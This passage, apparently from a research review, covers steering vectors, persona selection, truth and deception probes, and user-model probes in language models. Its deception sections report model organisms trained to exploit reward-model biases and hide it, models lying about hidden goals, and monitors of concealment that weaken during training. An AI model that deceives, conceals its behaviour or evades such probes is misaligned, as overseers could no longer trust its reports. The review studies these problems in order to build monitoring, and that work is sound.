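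The fixed strength is another likely cause. If activation lengths change as much during CrystalCoder's training as they do in OLMo 3, a factor of 40 can't suit every checkpoint. She and colleagues tested their settings on CrystalChat, where the usable range was narrow. At a factor of 40, adding the happiness vector to the last seven layers did almost nothing, adding it to the last 11 produced a happy reply, and adding it to the last 15 produced an irrelevant one. They chose settings that worked on the finished model, which may have suited late checkpoints better than early ones. Elsewhere in the paper, they give the most effective factor for the Crystal models as about 10.

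Scaling by activation length doesn't make models fully comparable either. When Jeong used this scaling and raised the relative strength tenfold in several small models, perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, rose from 30 to 52 in GPT-2. In the base version of Llama-3.2 3B it rose from 15 to 1,870, meaning the text became incoherent. Early and late checkpoints of a single model could differ in the same way.

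The dialogue training may have mattered too, because it makes the model more polite. One fine-tuned CrystalCoder model answered an insult by thanking the user for the compliment. Steering has to overcome this tendency before a reply sounds angry. A base model hasn't had this training, so it has no particular tendency to keep Alex polite when it continues a story about him.

The other differences seem less important. A scale anchored to the final model could make a moderate early effect look small, but shouldn't hide a strong one. Late layers could be a poor place to steer, since Jeong found emotions hardest to tell apart in the first quarter of SmolLM2's layers and at the end. But She and colleagues got better results from later layers, and it isn't clear why steering there would work worse only at early checkpoints. The percentages also depend on the length of the training run. CrystalCoder's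 sister model Amber trained on about 1.26 trillion tokens, so 12.6 billion tokens would be 1% of its training instead of 0.2%, a fivefold difference that is far short of 300-fold.

Finally, anger may form later than malice or rudeness. In OLMo 3, humour wasn't reliably steerable until about halfway through training, so anger could plausibly form late too. One could test these explanations by applying differences in means and relative strengths to the CrystalCoder checkpoints, with and without dialogue training. Neither study did this, so the explanations remain untested. Until someone does, the 68% figure is best understood as the point at which one particular method begins to work.

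### Expressing a trait and being steerable towards it

CrystalCoder could express anger in response to a prompt well before She et al. could steer it towards anger. They conclude that a model can represent a concept before the concept becomes steerable. They argue that this is because steering requires the concept to be linearly separable, meaning that a single direction distinguishes angry from non-angry text. For example, a model might handle angry customers and angry kings through separate mechanisms that share no direction. It could then write both kinds of text, but no single vector would steer it towards anger in general.

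The evidence for this gap is weaker than it sounds. She and her colleagues also measured how strongly new prompts activated the anger direction. The scores looked like noise before 48% of the way through training, and they became clear in the higher layers only after 68%. In their data, the direction became readable at about the same time as it became steerable. The model could write angry text before either happened, which suggests that at first no single direction existed or the method failed to find it.

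Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured how often each OLMo 3 checkpoint expressed a trait when the prompt called for it. This rate generally rose during pretraining, but steering vectors from checkpoints with low rates could steer as strongly as vectors from later checkpoints. Apertus-8B, the second model they studied, rarely wrote humorous text when prompted until late in pretraining, yet steering towards humour worked better in Apertus-8B than in OLMo 3. A trait can therefore be steerable while the model is still bad at expressing it on request. The method can't show whether steering works before the model expresses the trait at all, because it needs at least a few examples of the model expressing it.

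### Do the earliest vectors work in the finished assistant?

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also added vectors from early checkpoints to the final OLMo 3 Instruct model. They conclude that directions from very early in pretraining still steer the assistant. This is true in a statistical sense for evil and sycophancy, but the sizes of the effects matter:

| Trait | Earliest vector | Base model's vector | Instruct model's own vector |
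|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | +0.1 | +11.3 | +19.4 |
| Sycophantic | +4.7 | +7.1 | +20.1 |
| Impolite | +0.8, not significant | +9.6 | +20.6 |
| Humorous | +0.2, not significant | +1.2 | +8.6 |

The earliest evil vector raises the score by about 0.1 points out of 100, which is too small to notice. The increase can still be statistically significant if the unsteered scores are almost always zero. Evil vectors from later checkpoints mostly add one to five points until near the end of pretraining, when they add about eight. For rudeness, the effect isn't significant until about 3 trillion tokens, halfway through pretraining. Only sycophancy transfers reasonably well from the start. These results are closer to those for the harm direction in the same model, which began to control refusals in the finished assistant only from about step 100,000.

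Even within one study, the date for rudeness moves from 0.2% to 49% depending on whether one steers the early checkpoint itself or the finished assistant. This shows how much a date can depend on which model one steers, but it doesn't replicate the CrystalCoder result, because She and colleagues tested each vector in the checkpoint it came from.

The earliest vectors may represent the same trait as the final ones, even though the cosine between them is only about 0.3. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also extracted evil vectors from the base model in two other ways, using dialogues and short stories instead of descriptions of Alex. The three vectors had cosines below 0.5 with one another, yet each could steer the model in all three formats. Quite different directions can therefore produce evil text in the same model.

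The kind of evil that steering produces may change during pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted the evil continuations by motive. Harm as a means to an end was the most common motive throughout, but sadism, or harm for pleasure, became more frequent early in pretraining. Sycophantic continuations became less likely to avoid a problem by being indirect. Sadism also became more frequent in Apertus, but the change in sycophancy did not appear there.

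### What changes during post-training

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted new vectors after each stage of post-training. Steering towards evil had an effect of 32 points after SFT, 17 after DPO and 19 after RLVR. For sycophancy, the effect was 42, 26 and 20 points. They conclude that DPO causes most of the decrease.

With the base model's vectors, the effect of the evil vector fell by about half at DPO, from 24 points to 13, but that of the sycophancy vector fell only from 10 to 8. The larger drop in sycophancy may therefore partly reflect a change in the extracted vector rather than in how easily the model can be steered. For evil, a DPO-trained model might also refuse more often under steering, so it could produce less malicious text while still representing malice as clearly as before.

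A trait can be steerable even when the vector extracted for it has little effect. After SFT, the model's own rudeness vector had almost no effect (+2.5), which Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute to the polite example answers. But the base model's vector raised rudeness in the same SFT model by 20 points, though it was applied more strongly and at a later layer, so rudeness was evidently still steerable. The SFT model may have produced too little clearly rude text to yield a good vector.

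The results for Apertus are broadly similar. Its earliest public checkpoint comes after 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of pretraining, which is too late to confirm the very early dates. Steering towards evil and rudeness already worked at that checkpoint, while steering towards sycophancy first reached significance at 630 billion tokens. In the finished assistant, rudeness vectors worked well only if they were taken from checkpoints at about 3 trillion tokens or later. Evil vectors had little effect whichever checkpoint they came from, and even the one from the base model raised the score by only 4.5 points.

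### Does post-training select traits or build them?

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, because predicting text requires predicting what the people in it will say and do. On their account, post-training then selects one character, the Assistant, and refines it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues see their results as direct evidence for this view. They write that pretraining sets the persona and post-training "only tunes its volume".

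The first half of this claim is well supported. The early vectors come from long before midtraining, so the assistant-like text in that stage can't explain them. Other models also seem to have such traits before post-training. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had chat models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and computed the main directions along which the roles' activations differ. These directions were nearly identical in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 27B. Both versions processed text written by the chat model, so some of the similarity may come from the text. But they also found that steering base models towards the Assistant end of the main direction made them favour helpful human characters such as consultants and coaches.

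*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that emotion probes do equally well on base and instruction-tuned models. This shows only that emotions are readable in both, although the paper presents it as support for persona selection. The harmfulness probes also did well on base models, even though those models rarely refused harmful requests.

The second half, that post-training only adjusts the strength of existing traits, is harder to defend. If it were true, the base model's vectors should steer the finished assistant about as well as the assistant's own vectors do. At the same layer and strength, they produce 58% of the effect of the assistant's vectors for evil, 35% for sycophancy and 13% for humour. Post-training may have rotated the old directions, added new components to them, or changed how later layers respond. Some of the gap could also come from better extraction, since an assistant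 produces clearer examples of some traits.

*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) tests a similar idea by measuring how personas affect models' answers before and after training. Training could make a model more responsive to personas overall but less responsive to a particular attribute. In six of seven model pairs, adjusting the effects separately for each attribute and task predicted answers to new questions better than scaling them all by the same amount. The effects generally kept their direction, so the results are still compatible with selection, but only if post-training adjusts many traits separately.

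Marks and colleagues acknowledge that post-training can create new features. They cite work that found features specific to post-trained models, though in one study these made up less than 1% of the total. Many of these features relate to behaviours that post-training teaches, such as refusing or responding to false information. They also warn that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret, which would lead researchers to find more of them and underestimate how much is new.

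Experiments that change the training provide stronger evidence for selection than comparisons of directions. Marks and colleagues describe work in which training GPT-4o on a narrow kind of bad behaviour made it misbehave broadly. The feature that most strongly controlled this misbehaviour was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. In another experiment, adding descriptions of harmful AI behaviour to the pretraining data made the post-trained assistant behave worse. Both results suggest that post-training draws on characters the model learned in pretraining.

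One of Marks and colleagues' own experiments suggests that post-training may do more than select a character. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who would pose a probability puzzle if a coin landed heads and ask for help poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The message broke off before the result, and the model had to continue it as the user. It wrote heads 88% of the time and tails 1% of the time. Across many such pairs of tasks, its base model gave the outcome tied to the preferred task a probability of about 50%. Post-training had evidently changed the model's predictions even where the Assistant wasn't speaking. The Assistant's traits could be affecting other text, or the model could have a preference that doesn't belong to any character.

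## Where and when do truth and deception become readable?

A model can represent a statement as false and assert it anyway, and developers would like a probe that detects this. Researchers use the name "deception probe" for classifiers trained on quite different things, so we need to know what a probe detects before asking when it could first work.

### Truth, instructions and lies

Truth is the simplest of these concepts. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) built pairs of sentences such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps". A probe trained on such pairs learns to tell whether a statement is true, but the pairs contain no examples of someone lying.

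Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained a deception probe without any false statements. They cut the last five words from true statements and presented the rest as an assistant's reply. The system prompt, which sets the rules at the start of a conversation, described the assistant as either honest or deceptive. The probe read only the reply, which was the same in both cases, so it could detect only the effect of the system prompt.

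Lying on purpose is the hardest to label, because it depends on what the model believes. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, look for *knowing falsehoods*, statements that a model makes while believing them to be false, and leave intention aside. They accept three kinds of evidence for belief. The conversation may contain the fact, for example in a tool's output. The model may give the true answer once the pressure to lie is gone. Or its training may have required it to learn the fact.

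| What differs between the examples | What stays the same | What a probe can learn |
|---|---|---|
| one answer in a factual sentence | the rest of the sentence | whether the statement is true |
| the system prompt | the assistant's words | whether the model was told to deceive |
| what the model believes | the assistant's words | whether the model is knowingly saying something false |

Even the last of these doesn't cover all deception. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, includes leaving out relevant facts and framing true claims misleadingly. A probe for false statements would miss both, because neither requires a false statement.

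### Why predicting text rewards representing truth

A language model learns to predict text, including false text, so it isn't obvious why it should represent truth. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that representing truth helps the model predict text because false statements tend to occur together. A text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to later say that the Earth is flat, so a model that detects the first falsehood can better predict the second.

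They tested this with a tiny artificial language. Each training example has four tokens, x y x′ y′, which stand for two subjects, each followed by its attribute. An example might be "France Paris Italy Rome". Both attributes are correct with probability ρ, and otherwise both are random.

Suppose that a model has memorised every correct attribute and has to predict y′. If it ignores whether y was correct, the best it can do is give the correct y′ a probability of about ρ. If it checks y, it can be certain of y′ after a correct y and spread its guesses evenly after a wrong one. When there are many possible attributes, checking lowers the average loss by

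H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

The gain from representing truth is 0.69 nats at ρ = 0.5, but only 0.056 at ρ = 0.99 and zero at ρ = 1, so representing truth helps only when the text contains noise. Consistent with this, the truth encoding in the experiments took longer to appear at higher values of ρ and never appeared at ρ = 1.

In the main experiment, a one-layer model learned 512 subjects with ρ = 0.99. It memorised their attributes within the first 1,000 batches and then predicted the correct y′ with almost complete certainty, even after a false first pair. At around 7,500 batches, or about a million examples, a linear probe abruptly began to separate true sequences from false ones. At roughly the same time, the model began to use this distinction, becoming less confident of the correct y′ in false sequences.

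The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In a collection of annotated news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two events from the same article were both labeled "false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an article that correctly reports that a strike did not take place contains a "false" event. The result may therefore show that denials cluster, rather than untrue claims.

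### What normalization contributes

In the one-layer model, attention roughly averages what the subject and the attribute contribute. After memorisation, "France" contributes a vector for its correct attribute, Paris. Training also makes each attribute contribute the negative of its own vector. In "France Paris", the two cancel, while in "France Rome" both remain, so a false pair leaves a longer vector than a true one. (The model does the same with the vectors for subjects.)

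A linear probe can't use this difference directly. Before normalization, the activation h is a sum of one part from the subject and one from the attribute, so

h(France, Paris) + h(Italy, Rome) = h(France, Rome) + h(Italy, Paris)

A linear probe's scores must satisfy the same equation. If both true pairs scored above a threshold and both false pairs below it, the left side would be larger than the right, so no linear probe can separate the true pairs from the false ones.

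Layer normalization, a standard step in language models, divides the activation by its length. Suppose every activation includes the same fixed component of 1, and the total length is 1 for a true pair and 2 for a false one. After normalization, the fixed component is 1 for the true pair and 0.5 for the false one, so a linear probe can tell them apart. The same rescaling strengthens the model's prediction of y′ after a true pair, which lowers the loss. In the trained model, probes did no better than guessing before normalization but worked after it.

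### Truth in full-size models

Ravfogel and colleagues next trained small but otherwise ordinary transformers on sentences about real people, places and languages, pairing true sentences with true ones and false with false. The models again memorised first and encoded truth later.

They also tested Llama-3-8B, which they hadn't trained themselves. It gave a correct answer about 4.5 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two false ones. Probes on its middle and late layers classified statements as true or false with over 95% accuracy. Adding the difference between the average activations for true and false statements at layer 11 tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences.

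They studied the timing using checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B. Each prompt contained four factual statements, and the first three were either all true or all false. They used a probe to classify whether those three were true or false.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 5,000 | 44% | 0.65 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
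| 60,000 | 77% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

The probe improves without a sudden jump, while the model is still memorising. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest this is because a real model's training keeps introducing new facts. They also found no evidence that normalization makes truth readable in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers. Their toy model gives a possible reason for representing truth, but a large model probably computes it differently.

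Reassuringly, the scores start low. Unlike the harmfulness probes, these probes can't succeed on an untrained model just by counting words, because true and false statements mostly use the same words. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found the same with Llama-3.1-8B, where truth probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 with random weights and 1.0 with trained weights.

In Pythia-6.9B, truth becomes readable between steps 1,000 and 5,000, within the first 4% of pretraining. This estimate is rough because it comes from a preliminary analysis of one model, and the scores are noisy enough to drop from 0.84 to 0.78 between two late checkpoints.

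The number of labelled examples can also affect when in training truth appears to become readable. Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 base models with between 32 and a million labels each. A single-layer truth probe needed about 1,800 labels to get halfway from chance to its best performance in the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion weights), but only 15 in the largest (72 billion). If early checkpoints, like small models, need many labels, a study with a few hundred could miss an early representation of truth and date it too late.

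### When the answer ignores the truth

A model can answer wrongly even when a probe reads the truth almost perfectly. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probes with the answers of six base models and their post-trained versions. One task was to judge whether statements were true, including negated ones. Negated statements are tricky because a true one, such as "Paris is not in Italy", negates a false claim.

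Laubrock probed the last position of the prompt, just before the model answers, and decoded truth with accuracy at or near ceiling in every model. Several base models still gave poor answers that didn't reflect this information, and post-training corrected the answers. Refusal is similar in that base models can represent harm but mostly don't use that representation until post-training.

Laubrock located the repair by combining the lower layers of one checkpoint with the upper layers of another (model stitching) and by swapping activations between checkpoints. The responsible weights were in the middle layers. From mid-depth on, the repair was in the activations at the positions after the statement, where the prompt's question appears. In earlier layers, the statement's own activations also contributed in all four models that Laubrock traced, strongly in one. Post-training therefore changed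 more than the last step before the answer.

Post-training doesn't always bring a model's answers closer to what the model represents, though. Laubrock also asked the models whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds well, but the models' answers did not, and often ranked them in reverse. On average, post-training made the answers worse. In the two models with a checkpoint for every stage, the change happened during SFT.

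In a further experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to the fine-tuning data. The answers improved for newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed for chat messages. The model had evidently learned from the correct labels to rely on a feature that indicated the wrong answer in chats.

These results make it harder to detect lies by comparing a truth probe with a model's answer. The base models had no apparent reason to deceive anyone about negated statements, so a mismatch can mean that the model failed to use information it represents.

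### When concealment features appear

Few studies follow deception itself through training. *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, a post by the independent researcher James Hoffend, does so in a model organism, which is a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour. The model started as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and went through three stages of training. It first trained on documents about the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. DPO then taught it to exploit those biases, and adversarial training taught it to resist questions about what it was doing.

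Hoffend ran 3,573 pairs of responses through the model from each stage. In each pair, one response conceals the behaviour and the other confesses it. The table shows how much more active four sparse autoencoder features were on the concealing responses than on the confessing ones.

| Feature | After the documents | After DPO | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deflecting with appreciation | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
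| Deflecting with a stock self-description | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| Feature absent before this training | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| Feature that changes sign | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

The two deflection features hardly distinguished the responses until the adversarial training. Learning to exploit the biases was not enough to produce them. The third feature was strongest after the first stage and lost about 90% of its signal during DPO, so a monitor built on it would have weakened while the model was learning to misbehave.

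It is less clear what these features represent. Each version of the model read the same responses, without the questions that prompted them. A model trained to deflect politely may respond strongly to polite deflections because it has learned to write them, whether or not it represents an intention to hide something. The statistics are correlational and cover four of the 43 features from an earlier analysis. Hoffend also notes that the significance tests should have treated the responses as pairs. Averaging the activations over each response before applying the autoencoder may also have blurred features that are active on only a few tokens.

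The experiment also started from a finished chat model, so it can't show whether pretraining already produces features for concealment. It does suggest that a new kind of training can lead to new signs of concealment, even very late in a model's development.

### At what depth is deception readable?

If deception were a single concept, we might expect studies to agree roughly on where in the network it becomes readable. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) had models argue for right or wrong answers to multiple-choice questions and trained probes on the last token of each argument. Accuracy was close to 50% in the early layers, peaked about two thirds of the way through the network and then fell slightly. The best probes exceeded 90%, but those on models with 1.5 billion weights stayed near chance. The abstract lists Llama and Qwen models, but the six models in the methods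 section are all Qwen 2.5 models or DeepSeek reasoning models built on them.

Boxo and colleagues also counted how many directions carry the information. They trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what was left, and continued until accuracy fell to chance. This took about 20 rounds in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in the two models with the most directions.

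Those models don't necessarily have 100 kinds of deception, because a single difference between deceptive and honest arguments could survive many rounds of removal in thousands of dimensions. Suppose that the arguments differ by (1, 1), and that the first probe uses the direction (1, 0). Removing that direction leaves a difference of (0, 1), which the next probe can use. Removing the difference in means, here (1, 1), would have eliminated the whole difference in one step.

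Bajwa and Poesio found that deception became readable much earlier in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at layer 12 of 32, or 37.5% depth. High-stakes situations, in which a mistake could do serious damage, were most readable at 62.5% depth, and sycophancy, here agreeing with a user's false claim, at 59.4%. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that more complex concepts become readable later.

The estimate of the best layer for deception is imprecise because AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, and Bajwa and Poesio chose the earliest layer with the highest score. Layer 20, the best layer for high-stakes situations, would have worked almost as well for deception. The examples also differed in length, with a median of 58 tokens for high-stakes situations and six for deception.

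The two studies' results may also differ because the probes were trained on different things. To detect an instruction to deceive, a model only needs to carry information forward from the system prompt, which might take only a few layers. Recognising an argument for a wrong answer requires knowing the right answer and working out which answer the argument supports.

Bajwa and Poesio's tests support this reading. Four of their five probes scored above 0.95 on a second set in which only the system prompt differed. But on role-play scenarios in which the assistant either answered honestly or lied, the best probe scored 0.71. They point out that a similar probe scored 0.96 on the same scenarios in a model with 70 billion weights, so their model's small size may partly explain the lower score.

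Steering the model by adding the deception direction in layers 11 to 15 could make it more likely to judge a transcript deceptive, but barely changed how deceptively the model itself behaved in new scenarios.

### Different lies, different depths

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) directly compared probes at two depths, using several kinds of lies told by Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The probes were trained on a general collection of honest and deceptive responses. The AUROCs below are for logistic regression.

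| Lie | 20% depth | 66% depth |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false about the model | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Giving wrong answers about hazardous topics | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Denying knowledge of hazardous topics | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The deeper layer was better for the first two lies and much worse for the third. Moustafa and colleagues also trained probes separately on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. The best training set depended on both the lie and the depth, and was never a mixture of all three.

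These scores measure how well a probe trained on one kind of lie detects another, so the low ones don't show that the model fails to represent those lies at 20% depth. Moustafa and colleagues also trained probes on the same kind of lie they had to detect, and read the activations after asking the model whether it had been deceptive. Those probes scored at least 0.75 at both depths for every kind of lie.

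The probe has an AUROC of 0.14, so it usually ranks the honest answer as more deceptive than the lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports the same reversal, with an AUROC of 0.148, when Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct denies having hazardous knowledge. That probe was built by contrasting honest and deceptive personas, and on these lies it responded more to a reply's wording than to whether the model knew the answer.

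To remove wording as a cue, the study then added the same denial after every question and computed a direction that separates questions the model can answer from questions it can't. This knowledge direction distinguished lies from identically worded honest denials in two models, and narrowly in a third. The activations contained the information needed to recognise the lie, but a direction based on personas had not captured it.

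### Lying with and without an instruction

Researchers train most deception probes on models instructed to lie, but developers worry mainly about models that lie without being told to. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) compared the two kinds of lying in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Some prompts told the model to deceive. Others only gave it an incentive to do so, and a language model judged whether each response was honest.

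At layer 35, a little under halfway through the network, the directions for the two settings had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions. Both values are far above chance, so the directions share a component, but at a cosine of 0.5 that component accounts for only a quarter of either direction's squared length.

A probe trained on unprompted deception classified instructed deception with 98% accuracy. A probe trained on instructed deception classified unprompted deception with 89% accuracy, compared with 93% for a probe trained on unprompted deception. But when used to classify the type of lie, a probe trained on instructed lies correctly identified only 16% of unprompted fabrications and 39% of omissions. The component shared by instructed and unprompted deception seems to indicate that the model is being deceptive but to carry little information about how.

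Accuracy also depended on the position in the text. At the last token before the response, a probe could barely predict whether the model was about to deceive unprompted, with 53% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 93% when the probe was applied to the response itself. Some of that gain may come from the words of the lie, but the gap suggests that a monitor applied only to the prompt would miss most unprompted deception.

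Yet directions from that last prompt token were the best for steering. Adding the direction for unprompted fabrication raised the average fabrication score from 6 to 46 out of 100. The two results are compatible because a difference too small to classify single prompts can still show up when Luikham averages over many of them.

### Probes that read many layers

The best layer can differ from one kind of lie to the next, so a natural solution is to read several layers at once. Wu and Wei compared a probe on one layer with a probe that reads every layer and every token. For a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights, the all-layer probe has about 100,000 weights and the single-layer probe has fewer than 4,000. The single-layer probe approached its best performance with fewer labels, but the all-layer probe performed better when there were many labels. Which probe detects truth better at a given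 checkpoint may therefore depend partly on how many labels are available.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on 163,016 transcripts covering many kinds of knowing falsehoods. The probes read six layers between 30% and 90% depth. The most flexible probe is a small transformer that combines information across tokens and layers.

In the most revealing test, two model organisms denied in the same words that they had a certain hidden goal, but only one was telling the truth. The probe distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.995, although nearly all its training data consisted of lies recognisable from the transcript. It flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

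This is strong evidence that such a probe can detect more than wording. But the two models were trained differently, so their activations may differ for reasons unrelated to lying. A stricter test would use a single model that has one hidden goal and denies having several, so that its true and false denials come from the same weights.

Probes like this are promising for monitoring but not very helpful for locating a concept, because a good score doesn't show which of the six layers mattered. Finding out would require removing layers one at a time and retraining.

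### Is there one deception concept to date?

The main evidence for a single concept of deception is transfer between different kinds of deception. Directions for instructed and unprompted deception overlap, and a probe trained on varied falsehoods can detect a lie about a hidden goal. But a flexible probe can also succeed by combining several separate signals, so its success doesn't show that the model has a single concept.

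The reversed scores on denials of knowledge are harder to reconcile with a single concept, as are the results of *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), which compared 2,000 deception probes. The best single probe raised AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. The larger gain depends on choosing each probe after seeing the results, but experiments on synthetic data suggest that much of it is achievable when the type of deception is known in advance.

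The same study found that system prompt design explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than the choice of layer did. Two studies could therefore easily find "deception" at different depths because they worded their prompts differently.

It makes more sense to date the two parts of a knowing falsehood separately. The model has to represent that something is false, and it has to assert it anyway. Truth is easier to date, and results from the Pythia models suggest that it becomes readable early in pretraining. Researchers could also look for the assertion of a known falsehood before post-training, because base models can write dialogue for characters who lie. They could give each checkpoint stories in which one character knows a fact and denies it, and another gives the same denial without knowing the fact. Because the denials would be identical, a probe would have to use what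 the character knows to tell them apart. The first checkpoint at which the probe worked would date the model's representation of lying by characters. Whether the assistant later uses the same representation for its own lies would need a separate test.

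## Where does a model form its picture of the user?

Language models also form a representation of the person they are talking to, called a user model. It can include what the person has said about themselves and guesses based on their name, job or writing style. It matters for safety because a model may answer differently, or refuse different requests, depending on who seems to be asking. Estimates of where in the network it forms vary widely, partly because the experiments measure different things.

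### The first probes and a dashboard

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2-13B-chat to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Real conversations labelled with these attributes were hard to find, so they generated conversations by having language models play users with assigned attributes. On held-out conversations, the best probe for each attribute was 94% to 98% accurate.

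Accuracy generally rose with depth, but Chen and colleagues took these readings after adding an unfinished sentence to the conversation, such as "I think the gender of this user is". The next word would be the attribute, so late layers should represent it even if the model had not inferred it earlier. The rise in accuracy therefore shows where the model prepares an answer about the user. It may use the same information in earlier layers when writing an ordinary reply.

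Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes on the last token of the user's own message. These probes were slightly less accurate but better for steering. When the researchers added the probes' directions in layers 20 to 29 of 40, the model's answers changed as intended on 93% to 100% of test questions, compared with 80% to 93% for the first set. In one example, the model had suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After they set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

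Chen and colleagues built these probes into a dashboard that shows the four readings next to the chat and lets users correct them. The 19 people who tried it generally liked seeing the readings, which helped them notice biased answers. A follow-up by the same group, *What Kind of User Are You?*, found similar directions in several open-weight chatbots.

### Guessing from names and jobs

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, tested whether models infer a user's gender, race and class when the user doesn't state them. They trained probes on 2,500 prompts in which users stated these attributes. Each prompt also described someone else, such as a rich neighbour of a poor user, so that the probes would learn to track the user. They then applied the probes to prompts that gave only a name, a job or a preference.

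In Magistral 24B, the gender probe separated typically male from typically female first names with an AUROC of 0.989. Gender readings for occupations followed the actual share of women in each job, with rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.87 in the three larger models. Class readings followed wages less closely, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.70.

This is better evidence than a high score on the original prompts, because "My name is Connor" shares no gendered word with "I'm a man". But the occupation prompts mention only the user's own job. If "my sister is a nurse" changed the probe's reading just as much, the probe would be detecting an association with the word "nurse" rather than the model's guess about the user.

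The best layer was about halfway through Magistral 24B (20 of 40) and GPT-OSS 20B (13 of 24), but about four fifths of the way through Qwen3 14B (33 of 40) and OLMo 2 1B (13 of 16). AUROCs exceed 0.99 in some of these models, so tiny differences can decide which layer scores highest. The best layer is therefore a poor estimate of where the user model forms.

### What changes when one feature of a message changes

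An experiment from August 2026 measured how individual features of a message affect a model's picture of the user. The researcher made 520 pairs of messages from 48 neutral ones about topics such as travel, cooking and money, with the second message in each pair differing in one feature. The edits fell into ten categories, including emojis, slang, more complex grammar, typos and statements about oneself. The researcher then used probes to measure how Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct represented the user's age, gender, education, socioeconomic status and mood before and after each edit.

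Adding one emoji flipped the probe's reading of the user's gender in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female. Emojis also flipped its reading of socioeconomic status in 25% of pairs and of mood in 50%. Most of the effect remained when the emoji was in the middle of the message, so it doesn't depend on the emoji being close to where the probe reads.

| Edit | Effect on the reading |
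|---|---|
| One emoji | gender flips in 15% of relevant pairs |
| "Five-star" or similar | socioeconomic status flips in 6 of 10 pairs |
| "Cheapest" or similar | socioeconomic status flips in 1 of 16 pairs |
| More complex grammar | education rises in about 17% |
| Lowercase or missing punctuation | education falls in 7% |
| Typos | education falls in 8%, with one exception |
| Expanded contractions, British spelling | almost no effect on any attribute |

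The probe reads a neutral message as male with a probability of 0.94, so the flips are easier to interpret on the probe's underlying scale, the log-odds:

log-odds = log( p / (1 − p) )

A probability of 0.94 corresponds to log-odds of 2.75. "As a dad of three" raises the log-odds to about 5.5 (a probability of 0.996), while "as a mum of three" lowers them to about 0 (a probability of 0.5). The two phrases therefore shift the log-odds by about the same amount in opposite directions, even though the second leaves the probe's output evenly split between male and female for a mother.

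On average, an emoji moved the gender reading by 0.62, compared with 0.035 for a random edit, so the effect of emojis is real. But most emojis don't change the model's guess. Starting from 2.75, a shift of 0.62 would only lower the probability of "male" from 0.94 to 0.89. The flips must therefore come from messages already close to the boundary, or from emojis with an unusually large effect.

The pattern was similar when the researcher retrained the probes on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and an OLMo 2 model with 7 billion weights. Across the 50 combinations of edit and attribute, the effects had rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92 with those in the first model. The sizes of the effects were less consistent, with the standardised effect of emojis on the gender probe ranging from 9.4 to 23.4. In earlier tests by the same researcher, the mood probe only partly distinguished the user's own mood from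 the tone of the conversation, so mood may not be part of the model's picture of the user.

### What a crossing depth shows

The same experiment used activation patching to trace how an edit's effect moves through the 3-billion-parameter model. Suppose that message A contains an emoji and message B is identical except that it has none. At one layer, the researcher copies A's activations into the run on B, but only at the token positions that the messages share. One can express the result as the share of the original difference that these positions carry:

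share = (patched reading − reading for B) / (reading for A − reading for B)

The share is close to 0 in the first layers because only the emoji's own position contains any trace of the emoji. Attention then copies information to later positions, including the last one, which the probe reads. Once those positions contain the difference, the share is close to 1. The crossing depth is roughly the layer where this change happens.

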